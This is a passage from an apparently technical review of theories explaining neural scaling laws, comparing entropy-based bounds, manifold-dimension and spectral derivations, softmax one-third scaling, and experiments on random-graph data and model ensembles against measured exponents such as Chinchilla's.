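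This is the boldest assumption in the derivation, since real facts often follow from one another. Dębowski regards the separation as a mathematical idealization and wants to replace it with something more general. The "facts" could be about the world, or they could be the arbitrary forms of words, which a reader has to memorize.

The last step goes from Hilberg's hypothesis to model size. Suppose a model stores at most B nats of information, and test it on a text of s tokens. The entropy of the text is at least hs + A s^β, and what the model has stored can reduce its total surprise by at most B. The reducible loss per token is therefore at least

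A s^(β−1) − B/s.

A short text may contain so little extra information that the model could have stored all of it, in which case the formula is negative and sets no limit. In a very long text, the extra information is spread thinly over many tokens. The limit is strongest in between, where s^β = B/((1−β)A). Substituting this value gives βA s^(β−1), which is proportional to

B^(−(1−β)/β).

Some passages in this text must be at least as hard as the average, so the limit also applies to the hardest of the shorter test passages. The theorem therefore uses a worst-case test loss, whereas published scaling curves use an average.

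If stored information is proportional to the number of parameters, the size exponent can be at most (1−β)/β. A similar argument, with an extra condition on computation, limits the data exponent to at most 1−β. The Santa Fe process with independent draws reaches both limits, but for other sources the loss may fall more slowly.

### Comparison with measured exponents

With β = 0.8, the formulas give exponents of 0.25 for size and 0.2 for data, whereas Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.076 and 0.095. Both measurements are consistent with the theorem because they fall below its upper limits. But as a prediction of the curve, the size formula gives an exponent more than three times too large.

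Dębowski suggests that the amount of text might explain the difference, because β was estimated from billions of tokens and the 2020 exponents from trillions. But the 2020 study used about 23 billion tokens, so the gap in scale was much smaller.

Another suggestion is that parameter count is a poor measure of stored information. To reduce the exponent from 0.25 to 0.076, stored information would have to grow only as N^0.3. That seems unlikely because estimates put storage at a roughly constant 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, although those estimates are for models filled to capacity.

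A better explanation is that Kaplan and colleagues fitted their curves without a loss floor. Dębowski's exponents describe the loss above the entropy rate, so they should be compared with fits that include a floor. This comparison reverses the problem, because the refitted Chinchilla exponents, 0.348 for size and 0.366 for data, are both above the ceilings for β = 0.8. β would have to be at most 0.74 to allow the size exponent and at most 0.63 to allow the data exponent.

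The compression estimate of β is probably too high, and a fitted floor above the true entropy rate would make the measured exponents too large. The coupled formula of Videau and colleagues has lower floors and gives size exponents of 0.13 and 0.23, both below the ceiling of 0.25. So the theory can accommodate the published fits, but only because neither β nor the floor is known precisely.

The power law in Hilberg's hypothesis is itself uncertain. Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language*, counted how often blocks of characters recur in long texts and compared two formulas for how entropy grows with block length, a power of the length and a power of its logarithm. The logarithmic form often fitted at least as well. For one novel of about 587,000 characters, its R² was above 0.97, compared with 0.90 to 0.96 for the power law.

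If the extra information in text grew that slowly, the ceiling on the data exponent would rise to about 1. The lower limit on loss would also fall faster than any power of model size, so the entropy of text would no longer explain slow scaling. But the evidence doesn't establish such slow growth. In the novel, repeated blocks were at most about 60 characters long. Tanaka-Ishii also used Rényi entropies, which give more weight to common blocks than Shannon's entropy does, and did not separate out the steady part ht. Whether the entropy rate of language is above zero is still an open question.

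### Errors from limited size and limited data

Dębowski's theorem gives a lower bound on the loss. Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws*, prove an upper bound on the loss of a particular learner. They divide the reducible loss into two parts. One is the error that a restricted model would make even with ideal parameters. The other comes from having to learn those parameters from D examples, and it is at most the information in the restricted model divided by D.

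The formula is derived for an artificial data source. The inputs are lists of d random numbers, and a network with a single, infinitely wide hidden layer gives the probability that each input's label is yes rather than no. A constant K controls how widely the output weights are spread, so that only about K hidden units matter much. The source has to be infinitely complex, because otherwise models would stop improving beyond some size. It also has to be simple enough for a finite model to make progress, which is why K is finite.

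The learner is a network with n hidden units. It doesn't use gradient descent but performs exact Bayesian inference, meaning that it weighs every possible setting of its parameters by how well that setting explains the data. For this learner, the monograph by Jeon and Van Roy (2024), *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning*, gives the bound

reducible loss ≤ 11K/n + K(d + 4) ln²(4D)/D,

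where the loss is an average over the whole course of learning. Their shorter paper had 3K/n as the size term, for a learner with a less natural set of possible networks.

Their earlier paper, *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), gives the simplest explanation of the 1/n, building on a method Andrew Barron published in 1993. The approach is to draw n hidden units at random from the infinite network, choosing each with a probability equal to the size of its output weight, and then average their outputs, keeping the original signs. Each draw gives the right answer on average, with a variance of at most about K. As with independent errors in similar layers, averaging n draws cuts the squared error to at most about K/n, and the extra log loss can't exceed this squared error. Since the number of inputs d is fixed, the number of parameters is proportional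 to n, so the bound falls with a size exponent of 1.

An upper bound like this doesn't predict the curve. With K = 100 and n = 1,000, the size term is 1.1 nats, more than the 0.69 nats a learner would lose by always guessing fifty-fifty. Yet a network that kept the 1,000 most heavily weighted units, with their true weights, would have an expected error below a millionth of a nat, because the weights in this source shrink exponentially. The 1/n therefore comes more from the method of proof than from the source. Jeon and Van Roy conjecture, but haven't proved, that the bound in their shorter paper is tight apart from logarithmic factors.

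They also derive that model size and data should grow in proportion as the available computation increases, apart from logarithmic factors. This agrees with Chinchilla, and small experiments with up to about 150,000 examples gave a similar result. But any theory in which size and data have equal exponents implies the same division of computation, so we can't use the agreement to determine whether those exponents are 1 or one third.

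In their monograph, Jeon and Van Roy contrast their data term, which falls almost as 1/D, with Chinchilla's original data exponent of 0.28, and suggest that better training algorithms might close the gap. The difference may instead come from the data. A million draws from their source with K = 100 should include only about 900 different hidden units, whereas a million tokens of the Santa Fe process with β = 0.8 include about 86,000 different bits. If text is more like the Santa Fe process, no training algorithm can achieve a rate close to 1/D.

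### Predicting the data exponent from text

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) made a numerical prediction for real text and tested it. They propose that more data lets a model use words further back. Their prediction relies on two measurable properties of a text. The first is how quickly the next token becomes more predictable with context. They assume that its entropy given r previous tokens exceeds the entropy rate by an amount proportional to r^(−γ), which is Hilberg's hypothesis with γ = 1 − β. The second is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance r between them, which they model as r^(−c).

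A model can learn a correlation only if it stands out from chance coincidences in the training text. In D tokens, the random error in the frequency of any pair is of order 1/√D. A correlation at distance r is therefore detectable if r^(−c) is larger than D^(−1/2), so the longest usable context is about

r = D^(1/(2c)).

If the model quickly learns to use everything within that range, its remaining excess loss is r^(−γ), or

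D^(−γ/(2c)).

The researchers measured both exponents on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, and on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles.

| Text | γ | c | Predicted data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

On TinyStories, ten times as much data should extend the usable context about 3.7-fold and leave 65 percent of the excess loss.

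They then trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of each text. The measured exponents agreed with the predictions within their uncertainty, for fits to as many as 10 of the first 12 points on TinyStories and to all 8 points on WikiText. The theory also predicts how the loss at each context length depends on the amount of data. When the researchers rescaled these loss curves using γ and c, the curves fell approximately onto a single one, which is a harder test than matching one exponent.

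This is the most successful quantitative prediction among the entropy arguments, although it isn't quite independent of training. Long sequences can't be counted directly, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of their own trained models. Different architectures gave nearly the same value, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. The correlations in WikiText follow two power laws, and the prediction uses the one for short distances. Even with the largest datasets, the usable context was only a few tens of tokens, far less than current language models use. The rescaling treats the loss floor as negligible, so these exponents may not be comparable with Chinchilla's.

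Their estimates of γ imply a Hilberg exponent β of 0.68 for TinyStories and 0.74 for WikiText, lower than the value from compression. These lower values raise Dębowski's ceiling on the size exponent to 0.48 for TinyStories and 0.36 for WikiText. Both ceilings allow Chinchilla's 0.348, though WikiText's only just does. The refitted data exponent of 0.366 still exceeds the corresponding ceilings of 0.325 and 0.265, but it comes from a different collection of text.

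The theory doesn't predict how loss depends on model size. Cagnetta and colleagues deliberately used models large enough that size didn't limit performance, and model size, N, doesn't appear in their formula. Parameters can't simply be substituted for data in the theory, because more text reduces the random error in the frequencies of word pairs, while a larger network trained on the same text faces the same error.

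Extending the argument to model size requires knowing how many parameters a network needs to use context at distance r. If that number grew as r^q, the excess loss would fall as N^(−γ/q), and a size exponent of 0.35 would require q to be a little below 1. The statistics of the text don't determine q, which depends on how efficiently a network represents what it has learned.

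## Approximating a smooth function with more parameters

Approximation theory gives another estimate of how many parameters a network needs for a given accuracy, based on the geometry of the data. Suppose a photographer takes thousands of pictures of a lamp that can only rotate on its base. Each picture may contain a million pixel values, but a single number, the lamp's angle, determines all of them. The pictures therefore lie along a one-dimensional curve in a million-dimensional space. The intrinsic dimension of a dataset, d, is the number of independent ways in which the data vary.

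Sharma and Kaplan (2020) propose in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* that a trained network maps its inputs onto a surface of fairly low dimension, and that a larger network divides this surface into smaller regions. The loss then depends on how wide the regions are, and when the surface has many dimensions, making each region slightly narrower requires many more regions.

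### The 4/d law

Let the data fill a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and let a network with N parameters cut it into N smaller cubes with sides of length s. (A linear fit in each cube really takes d + 1 parameters, which changes the constant but not the exponent.) Since N = s^(−d), the side of each small cube is

s = N^(−1/d).

Within each cube, the network approximates the true function by a linear one. If the function is smooth, Taylor's theorem says that the error of the best linear fit is proportional to s². A squared-error loss squares this again, so

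R(N) ∝ s⁴ = N^(−4/d).

The 4 comes from using linear pieces. If the network could only assign a constant value to each cube, the error would be proportional to s and the exponent would be 2/d. Sharma and Kaplan use linear pieces because networks with ReLU units compute piecewise linear functions. Such a network can have far more than N pieces, but it can't adjust them all independently.

Halving the width of the regions cuts the loss to a sixteenth in any number of dimensions, but it takes 4 times as many parameters on a two-dimensional surface and about 4,000 times as many in 12 dimensions. This gives a specific reason for diminishing returns and suggests why the power law lasts so long. If the dimension d is large, even an enormous increase in the number of parameters N changes the resolution only modestly, so the curve has little opportunity to change shape.

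Solving the formula for d gives d = 4/a, where a is the measured size exponent. The 2020 exponent of 0.076 gives about 53 dimensions, and Chinchilla's 0.34 gives about 12. Sharma and Kaplan used the 2020 exponent, but Chinchilla's is the better comparison, as it was for Dębowski's exponents, because it comes from a fit with a floor.

The derivation is also harder to justify with the larger figure. A billion regions in 53 dimensions divide each direction into only about 1.5 parts, so each region spans about two thirds of the surface in each direction, and an argument about small regions hardly applies. In 12 dimensions, a billion regions give 5.6 parts per direction, which is coarse but more plausible.

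Sharma and Kaplan state the law as a lower limit on the exponent, and they expect the exponent to equal that limit only for functions without special structure. If a function is the sum of two parts that depend on separate inputs, for example, a network can learn each part separately, and the exponent then depends on the larger of the parts' dimensions instead of their total.

### Do the measured dimensions match?

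The law would be circular if the only evidence for d were the loss curve, so Sharma and Kaplan estimated d from the vectors in a trained network's last hidden layer. They compared each vector's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the second distance is more than x times the first with probability x^(−d). For example, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for about half the points on a line, but for only about one in a thousand points in ten dimensions. The method is fairly accurate up to about 20 dimensions and usually underestimates d beyond that.

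The first test used teacher networks with random weights and 2 to 19 inputs, and students of different sizes trained on unlimited examples. The table shows some of the results from the journal version, *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension* (2022), along with the results for images and text.

| Task | Dimension implied by the loss curve (4/a) | Measured dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher with 2 inputs | 3.9 | 1.9 |
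| Teacher with 6 inputs | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| Teacher with 12 inputs | 10.0 | 10.5 |
| Teacher with 19 inputs | 13.3 | 13.7 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 17.8 | 17.0 |
| Text (GPT-2, 117 million parameters) | 53 | above 90 |

The artificial tasks agree well with the law, except for the two-input teacher. Across all the teachers, a line fitted to the cross-entropy results gave a measured dimension of 4.08/a, against a predicted 4/a. The law also passed two tests that were harder to pass by luck. When Sharma and Kaplan replaced the squared error with the error raised to other powers p, the exponent changed roughly as 2p/d, as the derivation requires. When they added the outputs of teachers with separate inputs, the measured dimension was about the sum of the separate dimensions, but the exponent still followed the largest one.

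The CIFAR-10 result, for small photographs in ten classes, is less certain than it looks, because even the smallest networks did better on their training images than on new ones, and the training loss implies 14.2 dimensions instead of 17.8. On three other image collections, the loss followed a power law less clearly. Sharma and Kaplan also cite separate studies of stronger CIFAR-10 networks, which found an exponent of about 0.5 for the error rate and a dimension of about 8. These values fit the law, although they come from different experiments.

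The evidence is weakest for language. The measured dimension, above 90, is consistent with the lower limit, which then requires only an exponent of at least 0.044. But it is far from the 53 implied by the 2020 exponent and nearly eight times the 12 implied by Chinchilla's. Since the method tends to underestimate large dimensions, the real gap may be wider. The vectors from a single passage of 1,024 tokens had a dimension of only about 7, so text may not have a single intrinsic dimension. The output of the first attention layer had 50 to 80 dimensions, which would have matched the 2020 exponent, but Sharma and Kaplan did not count it because an early layer doesn't isolate what matters for predicting the next token.

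### Adding up the variance that a model misses

A related derivation replaces the regions with directions. Find the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. The list of variances is called the spectrum of the data. Suppose that the variance along the k-th direction is proportional to k^(−(1+a)), that the correct answer depends equally on every direction, and that a model with N parameters captures the first N directions perfectly. Its squared error is then the sum of the variances it misses:

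R(N) ∝ (sum of k^(−(1+a)) over all k > N) ≈ N^(−a)/a.

This is the largest-first argument for diminishing returns, where the gains are variances. It adds a way to measure the gains before anyone trains a network.

Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, measured these spectra for CIFAR-10 and for Wikipedia tokens converted into GPT-2's starting vectors. From about the tenth direction onwards, both spectra followed a power law over a few orders of magnitude. Neither had a gap separating a few important directions from noise, so a model can always do slightly better by capturing more directions.

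Real networks aren't given the best N directions, so Maloney and colleagues analysed a model that takes as input N random mixtures of a much larger number M of hidden quantities and fits only the weights on those mixtures. The power law in the data still produces a loss that falls as N^(−a). For a = 0.34, their formula puts the missed variance at about 1.7 times what the best N directions would leave, whatever the value of N, so choosing features at random raises the loss without changing the exponent.

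With limited data as well as limited size, and with suitable regularization, the loss in their simulations closely followed

(1/N + 1/D)^a − (1/M)^a,

multiplied by a constant, where D is the number of training examples. This has the same coupled shape as the formula that Videau and colleagues fitted to language models. The agreement is only partial, because the language-model fits had exponents well below 1 on N and D inside the bracket. Without noise, the loss in the spectral model drops to zero once both N and D exceed M. Maloney and colleagues note that language models have shown no sign of reaching such a point.

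The spectral and geometric derivations are closely connected. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) considers a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are to each other in a model. The kernel has its own spectrum, which must fall at least as fast as k^(−(1+t/d)) if the kernel has t continuous derivatives on a d-dimensional surface. When the spectrum falls exactly that fast, a equals t/d, and t = 4 gives the 4/d law. More dimensions therefore give a flatter spectrum and a smaller exponent. In random-feature models trained on reduced images of handwritten digits, Bahri and colleagues found that the exponents for both model size and data agreed with the spectrum's.

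This partly explains why a spectrum should follow a power law, which is just assumed in the sum over missed directions. But smoothness only sets a minimum rate at which the spectrum falls, and nobody has an independent value of t for text.

### Limited resolution and random fluctuations

Both derivations describe what Bahri and colleagues call resolution-limited scaling, where the model or dataset is too small to capture the function's details. They distinguish this from variance-limited scaling, where the remaining improvement comes from reducing random fluctuations.

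To see how fluctuations affect the loss, take a fixed training set and make the network wider and wider. Its predictions approach those of an infinitely wide network. A network of finite width m differs from that limit partly because of its random starting weights, and the variance of its predictions around the limit is proportional to 1/m. If ε is the deviation in a prediction, the loss is approximately

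L(f + ε) ≈ L(f) + L′(f)ε + L″(f)ε²/2,

where f is the prediction of the infinitely wide network. Positive and negative deviations mostly cancel in the middle term, and the average of ε² is proportional to 1/m. The loss therefore approaches its limit as 1/m, whatever the data look like.

The same reasoning applies to data. A small network trained on more and more examples approaches the loss it would reach with unlimited data, and the difference falls as 1/D. This gives four cases:

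| What grows | What stays fixed | How the loss approaches its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Practically unlimited data | Power of N that depends on the data |
| Data | Practically unlimited model size | Power of D that depends on the data |
| Width | A small training set | 1/m |
| Data | A small model | 1/D |

Bahri and colleagues found exponents close to 1 in the last two cases for several architectures, image datasets and loss functions, including cross-entropy. Their width experiments used only about 100 training examples and networks with widths much larger than 100. They subtracted the loss of the infinitely wide network to isolate the effect of finite width.

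Language models are normally in the first case, since their training data contain far more than they can learn. The fluctuation argument therefore doesn't directly explain why the loss of a Chinchilla model falls with width. Liu and Gore's width exponent of about 1 could also come from interference between overlapping features, so the exponent alone isn't enough to distinguish the two mechanisms. Averaging the outputs of several networks that differ only in their starting weights might distinguish them, because it should remove much of the loss from random fluctuations but little of the loss from limited resolution.

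### Cross-entropy and learned features

The spectral derivation assumes a squared-error loss, features that stay fixed or nearly fixed during training, and a power-law spectrum. Language models use cross-entropy and learn their features, which is an obvious reason to doubt that the derivation applies to them.

Cross-entropy is the smaller difficulty. Sharma and Kaplan point out that if a model's probabilities q are close to the true probabilities p, the extra loss is roughly quadratic in q − p, and the exponent stays the same. The approximation gets worse as q moves away from p. If a word has a true probability of 0.9 and the model assigns it 0.88, the quadratic formula overestimates the extra loss by about 11 percent. If the model assigns it 0.5, the formula gives 2.4 times the correct value. The argument therefore applies better to small improvements in a good prediction than to facts the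 model hasn't learned at all.

The random-feature model's lack of feature learning is harder to dismiss. Training changes only the weights on fixed features, while in a real network it also changes the features, which could alter the spectrum. Maloney and colleagues reply that feature learning probably isn't essential to scaling laws, because their model reproduces the familiar curves without it. Their result shows that a power law can arise without feature learning, but not whether learned features change the exponent.

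Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, addressed this with a model whose features can change during training. For the case in which the answer depends equally on every direction, their formulas give these exponents:

| | Fixed features | Learned features |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | a | a |
| Training time | a/(1 + a) | 2a/(1 + 2a) |

With a = 0.348, learning the features raises the exponent for training time from 0.26 to 0.41 and leaves the exponent for model size unchanged. If data can stand in for training time, as Liu and Gore assume, these two values can be compared with the refitted Chinchilla data exponent of 0.366, which lies between them. The comparison is loose because the model uses squared error and a simplified form of gradient descent. More generally, feature learning helped only on tasks that were hard to learn with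 the initial features. Bordelon and colleagues argue that real datasets are usually hard in this sense, and their experiments with image networks supported the predicted speed-up in training.

The unchanged size exponent seems to support the spectral derivation, but it depends largely on a restriction in the model. The network can strengthen or weaken combinations of its N initial features but can't create features outside their span. Bordelon and colleagues imposed this restriction because without it, even a model with a single feature could have fitted the target perfectly, and size would not have mattered. Real networks must fall somewhere between these extremes. Bahri and colleagues found that trained features scaled noticeably better than random ones.

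Newer theories make fewer assumptions. *Learning reshapes power-law anisotropy in internal representations* (2026) finds that the spectrum inside a network steepens as the network learns, starting with the strongest directions, but hardly changes if the features stay nearly fixed. The steepening appeared in both a nonlinear network and the solvable linear one. If large language models behave similarly, the spectrum of the raw data can't be the only one that matters.

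*Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery* (2026) attributes the power law to the learning process. The network recovers hidden features one after another, each rather suddenly, much as in the long-tail picture of rare skills, but the strength of the features must still follow a power law. The analysis concerns the amount of data and assumes Gaussian inputs, a hierarchy of features fixed in advance, and training one layer at a time. *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) derives exponents for two other simple kinds of network that learn features. These exponents depend on the amount of data and the strength of weight decay, with plateaus between some regimes. None of these theories yet predicts the size exponent of a transformer trained on text.

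### Do scaling laws belong to the data?

If the spectrum of the data determines the exponent, scaling laws may be mainly a property of datasets. On this view, natural text and images contain detail at every level, and any sufficiently flexible network learns the strongest patterns first and weaker ones as it grows. A network ten times larger learns about ten times as many patterns, but the new ones matter less. The architecture can shift the scaling curve and perhaps change its slope, but the data determine its general form.

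Several observations fit this view. Sharma and Kaplan note that transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of language model, had similar exponents over a wide range of sizes. Bahri and colleagues merged the 100 classes of an image collection into broader categories and saw no visible change in the exponent for dataset size. Adding noise to the images of another collection, which changes the inputs but not the labels, strongly affected the exponent.

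Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025) object in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* that different architectures trained on the same data should then show similar power laws, but don't when measured. The measurements they cite are mainly of weight-matrix spectra, so they don't directly contradict similar exponents for test loss. In their theory, correlations in the data are only one of three independent influences on these spectra, along with the training process and the structure of the network's features.

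The data clearly influence the exponent, but evidence about the loss itself also counts against a view based on data alone. Barkeshli and colleagues found that the size exponents for the same text depended on the training settings. They also found power laws even for random walks on graphs without power-law correlations, so a power-law spectrum in the data doesn't seem to be necessary.

Another reply is that the spectrum explains the curve but not what large models can do. The spectrum contains only second-order statistics, which describe how pairs of quantities vary together. Suppose someone trained a large model on random numbers with the same spectrum as embedded text. According to the theory, its loss would fall with the same exponent, but it would not learn to answer a question or write a program, because the numbers contain no grammar, arithmetic or facts. Similarly, the random-feature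 model follows a power law without learning any representation of its inputs.

The argument is convincing about abilities, but its concession about the loss curve goes too far. Maloney and colleagues passed two datasets with 784 inputs each through a layer of random ReLU units. One was artificial data with a power-law spectrum, and the other was images of handwritten sevens and nines. They chose the artificial spectrum so that the two loss curves would start with the same slope. The loss on the artificial data stopped improving once there were more training examples than inputs, but the loss on the real images kept falling. The ReLU layer extended the spectrum's power law for both datasets, so the spectrum alone doesn't explain the difference. They suggest that the artificial inputs had lost information needed to predict the answers, whereas the pixels of a real digit still contain it in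 a form that nonlinear features can recover.

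## Experiments that separate the explanations

Several explanations predict a power law with an exponent between 0.2 and 0.5, so fitting another curve to results from ordinary text won't distinguish them. A better test is to remove one proposed cause and see whether the power law remains. Researchers have trained models on data without power laws, bypassed the output function during training, and compared groups of small models with single large ones.

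### Must the data contain power laws?

The long-tail, entropy and spectral arguments all assume a power law in the data. Barkeshli and colleagues built a dataset without one. They drew a random graph with 8,192 nodes and 53,292 connections, in which every pair of nodes was equally likely to be connected. They then generated sequences by random walks, which move at each step to a neighbour of the current node, chosen with equal probability. Each node was a token, and the model had to predict the next node in the walk.

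The nodes have about 13 neighbours on average, and few have many more or fewer, so there is no long tail of rare tokens or transitions. Correlations along the walk fade exponentially with distance. An ideal predictor would assign equal probability to each neighbour of the current node and none to other nodes, which leaves an irreducible loss of about 2.6 nats.

Two-layer transformers still produced power laws, with average exponents of 1.03 for model size at a fixed amount of data and 0.75 for data at a fixed model size. An exponential curve with a floor had 6.6 times the squared error of the power law for size and 24 times for data. A "scale-free" graph, in which a few nodes have very many connections, contains power laws itself, but it gave similar results and a slightly worse fit for size.

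This refutes the claim that a power law in the loss requires one in the data. It is also hard to reconcile with the geometric argument, because the nodes are separate symbols that don't obviously lie on a smooth surface. But it doesn't show that the power laws in real text are irrelevant, since different causes can produce similar curves.

The exponents also varied between graphs of the same type. One with 1,000 nodes and 5,000 connections gave exponents of 0.67 for model size and 0.68 for data. Barkeshli and colleagues warn that their random-graph results needed careful tuning and that the fitted exponents changed with the range of sizes included.

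A program that counted transitions and used the observed frequencies would have an excess loss falling as 1/D, as in the coin example. The transformers improved more slowly than that, so the information in the data didn't limit them. Model size may have a similar explanation. At a fixed amount of data, every model takes the same number of training steps, and larger models learn more in those steps. Barkeshli and colleagues suspect that a small model could often represent the answer but training doesn't find it. They suggest that the power law in size might disappear if models of every size were trained with the best possible optimizer.

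That would revive Dauphin and Bengio's suspicion that large neural networks waste capacity, but Volkova and colleagues' optimizer tests on real language models count against it.

### Simplifying language in steps

Barkeshli and colleagues also started from real text and removed structure. They counted 130 million different pairs of neighbouring tokens in a collection of educational web pages, kept the roughly 33 million that occurred more than five times, and used them to generate text in which each token depends only on the one before it. To produce text with intermediate amounts of structure, they sampled from one- and two-layer transformers trained on the web pages. They then trained new two-layer transformers on each kind of text. The entropies in the table are rough estimates from the fitted floors.

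| Training text | Entropy (nats per token) | Size exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token pairs only | 5.40 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Written by a one-layer model | 4.04 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Written by a two-layer model | 3.81 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real web pages | 3.18 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The size exponent halved, with nearly all of the drop coming in the first step, when tokens began to depend on more than one predecessor. The later differences were smaller than the variation between fits at different amounts of data (standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.13). Text from a four-layer model gave almost the same result as text from a two-layer one, perhaps because a two-layer student can't capture the difference. The data exponent stayed near 0.5, drifting down slightly.

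The first row is the most informative. Text generated from token pairs has roughly the same word frequencies as real text, so it still follows Zipf's law for words, but its size exponent is twice as large. Word frequencies alone therefore can't determine the exponent. A long-tail theory could still be right if its units are skills or facts that depend on longer stretches of text, but the frequencies of those units can't be measured by counting words.

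These results also weaken some apparent support for the 1/m law for width. The exponent of 0.50 for web pages matches that law only if N excludes the token table, but Barkeshli and colleagues included the table, which grows only in proportion to width. Across widths of 128 to 4,096, the total parameter count grows about 90-fold for a 32-fold increase in width, so a 1/m law would give a size exponent of roughly 0.77. The measured exponent is well below that for real text and above it for token pairs. At least in these shallow models, the width exponent seems to depend on the text.

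### Can softmax produce the law?

Softmax exponentiates a model's scores, so the model can give one token nearly all the probability only by raising that token's score far above the others. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* shows that this requirement alone can make the loss fall as a power law of training time.

The paper analyses a single-layer student that learns to copy a fixed teacher. Let β be the overall size of the student's scores, and suppose the student already ranks the answers correctly. If the top two scores differ by βg on some input, and the teacher is almost certain of the top answer, the student's loss on that input is about ln(1 + e^(−βg)). This is negligible unless g is smaller than about 1/β, so only near-ties still matter. If the values of g have a density ρ close to zero, the average loss is

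L ≈ ρ ∫ ln(1 + e^(−βg)) dg = π²ρ/(12β), with g running from 0 to infinity.

Doubling the scores halves the share of inputs that are still undecided. Gradient descent raises β in proportion to the downward slope of the loss, so

dβ/dτ ∝ 1/β²,

where τ is training time weighted by the learning rate. The solution is β ∝ τ^(1/3), and therefore

L ∝ τ^(−1/3).

Halving the loss takes eight times as much training, because as the model becomes more confident, it has fewer inputs left to learn from and the gradient shrinks. This happens even if the data don't follow a power law, as long as they contain enough near-ties.

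Kühn, Thelge and Rosenow (2026), in *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification*, derive the same law without assuming that the student already ranks the answers correctly. In their model, the share of wrong answers also falls with an exponent of 1/3, but this is because noise from small batches of training examples keeps disturbing the boundaries between answers. Gradually lowering the learning rate reduces that noise and can raise the exponent for wrong answers towards 1/2, but it slows the fall in the loss.

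The one-third law holds only while β is large but still far below the teacher's value. With flat targets, the toy model's loss fell roughly exponentially. The paper estimated a minimum β for language by treating Chinchilla's original loss floor of 1.69 nats as an upper bound on the next token's entropy. That bound corresponds to a β of at least 6.87 in the toy model, above the value of about 4.55 at which the power law should begin.

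Language is thus just on the right side of the boundary. Between those two values β can grow only 1.5-fold, which by the one-third law takes about 3.4 times as much training. Real training runs are far longer than that. The estimate is crude, since the entropy of text may be lower and real scores don't follow the toy model's bell curve, but the output layer seems unlikely to produce a long power law.

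In measurements on Pythia models, the loss followed the one-third law closely, and the output scores at first grew at about the predicted rate. The scores then stopped growing, but the loss kept falling as before. The paper suggests that the weights were still rotating towards better directions, which its equations don't cover.

*Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore, 2026) offers another answer. Attention also uses softmax, which sets how much each earlier token contributes and often has to concentrate on very few of them. Late in Pythia's training, the scores in some attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) were still growing with an exponent near 1/3.

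To test this, they trained a 160-million-parameter Pythia model to reproduce the raw output scores of an already trained copy, using squared error, which removed the output softmax from the training objective. If that softmax had been the only bottleneck, the loss should have converged quickly. The output scores did settle, but the scores in some attention heads kept growing, and the loss still had a tail with an exponent of about 1/3. The experiment used only one small model, but it removed the proposed cause directly. Softmax may well explain the training curve, but more through attention than through the output.

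The mechanism does not explain why larger models do better. After a separate floor was subtracted for each Pythia model, all sizes followed the same curve in training time, so size affected only the floors. The one-third law also fits some data exponents poorly, such as the 0.75 on the random graph and the 0.41 to 0.51 for two-layer models of real text. The random graph may lack the near-ties that the derivation needs. For text, the mismatch may arise because the amount of data is only a rough substitute for τ.

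### Data first, softmax later?

Liu and Gore propose that the fixed exponent and the theories based on data could both be right, but at different stages of training. Early in training, a model's outputs are fairly flat and softmax is almost linear, so the exponent depends on the data. This would allow the lower values that Cagnetta and colleagues derived from text. Later, the outputs become sharp and the one-third law applies.

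It is difficult to explain how a data term falling as D^(−0.15) could give way to a softmax term falling as D^(−0.33), because when two power laws add up, the steeper one fades first and the shallower one remains. Kühn and colleagues show this in a model of many separate tasks, in which the k-th most common task has a frequency proportional to k^(−ν). The total error falls with whichever exponent is smaller, 1/3 or 1 − 1/ν. With ν = 1.24, the second exponent is 0.19, so rare tasks hide the one-third law, which appears in the total only if ν is above 1.5.

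A model that can hold only the most common tasks instead approaches an error floor set by the tasks it lacks, and its error above that floor falls with an exponent of 1/3. Fitting a separate floor to each model, as in the Pythia analysis, would count the error from the rare tasks as part of the floor and leave only the one-third law visible. Softmax would then govern the improvement with training time, and the long tail would govern the improvement with size. This division seems more plausible than a switch from one regime to the other, but researchers haven't tested it on a language model. In Kühn and colleagues' model, each task on its own follows the one-third law, however rare it is, so a test could look for the same pattern in a language model.

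### Do added parameters merely average errors?

If a large model were just an average of many small ones, dividing its parameters among several separately trained models would not increase the loss. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) averaged the predictions of two or three models and compared the result with a single model that had the same total number of parameters and the same training data. They used Pythia and their own models, which read text one byte at a time. Most of the ensembles had a higher loss than the single model, although the gap generally narrowed as the models grew.

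This comparison gives an estimate of how much of the error is independent. Averaging two models removes half of the independent part. With a loss exponent of 0.2, close to the Pythia fit, doubling the parameters of one model removes 13 percent of its reducible loss. A pair can beat the larger model only if independent errors make up more than about a quarter of the reducible loss. Since most pairs did worse than the larger model, roughly three quarters or more of the reducible loss must come from mistakes that separately trained models share.

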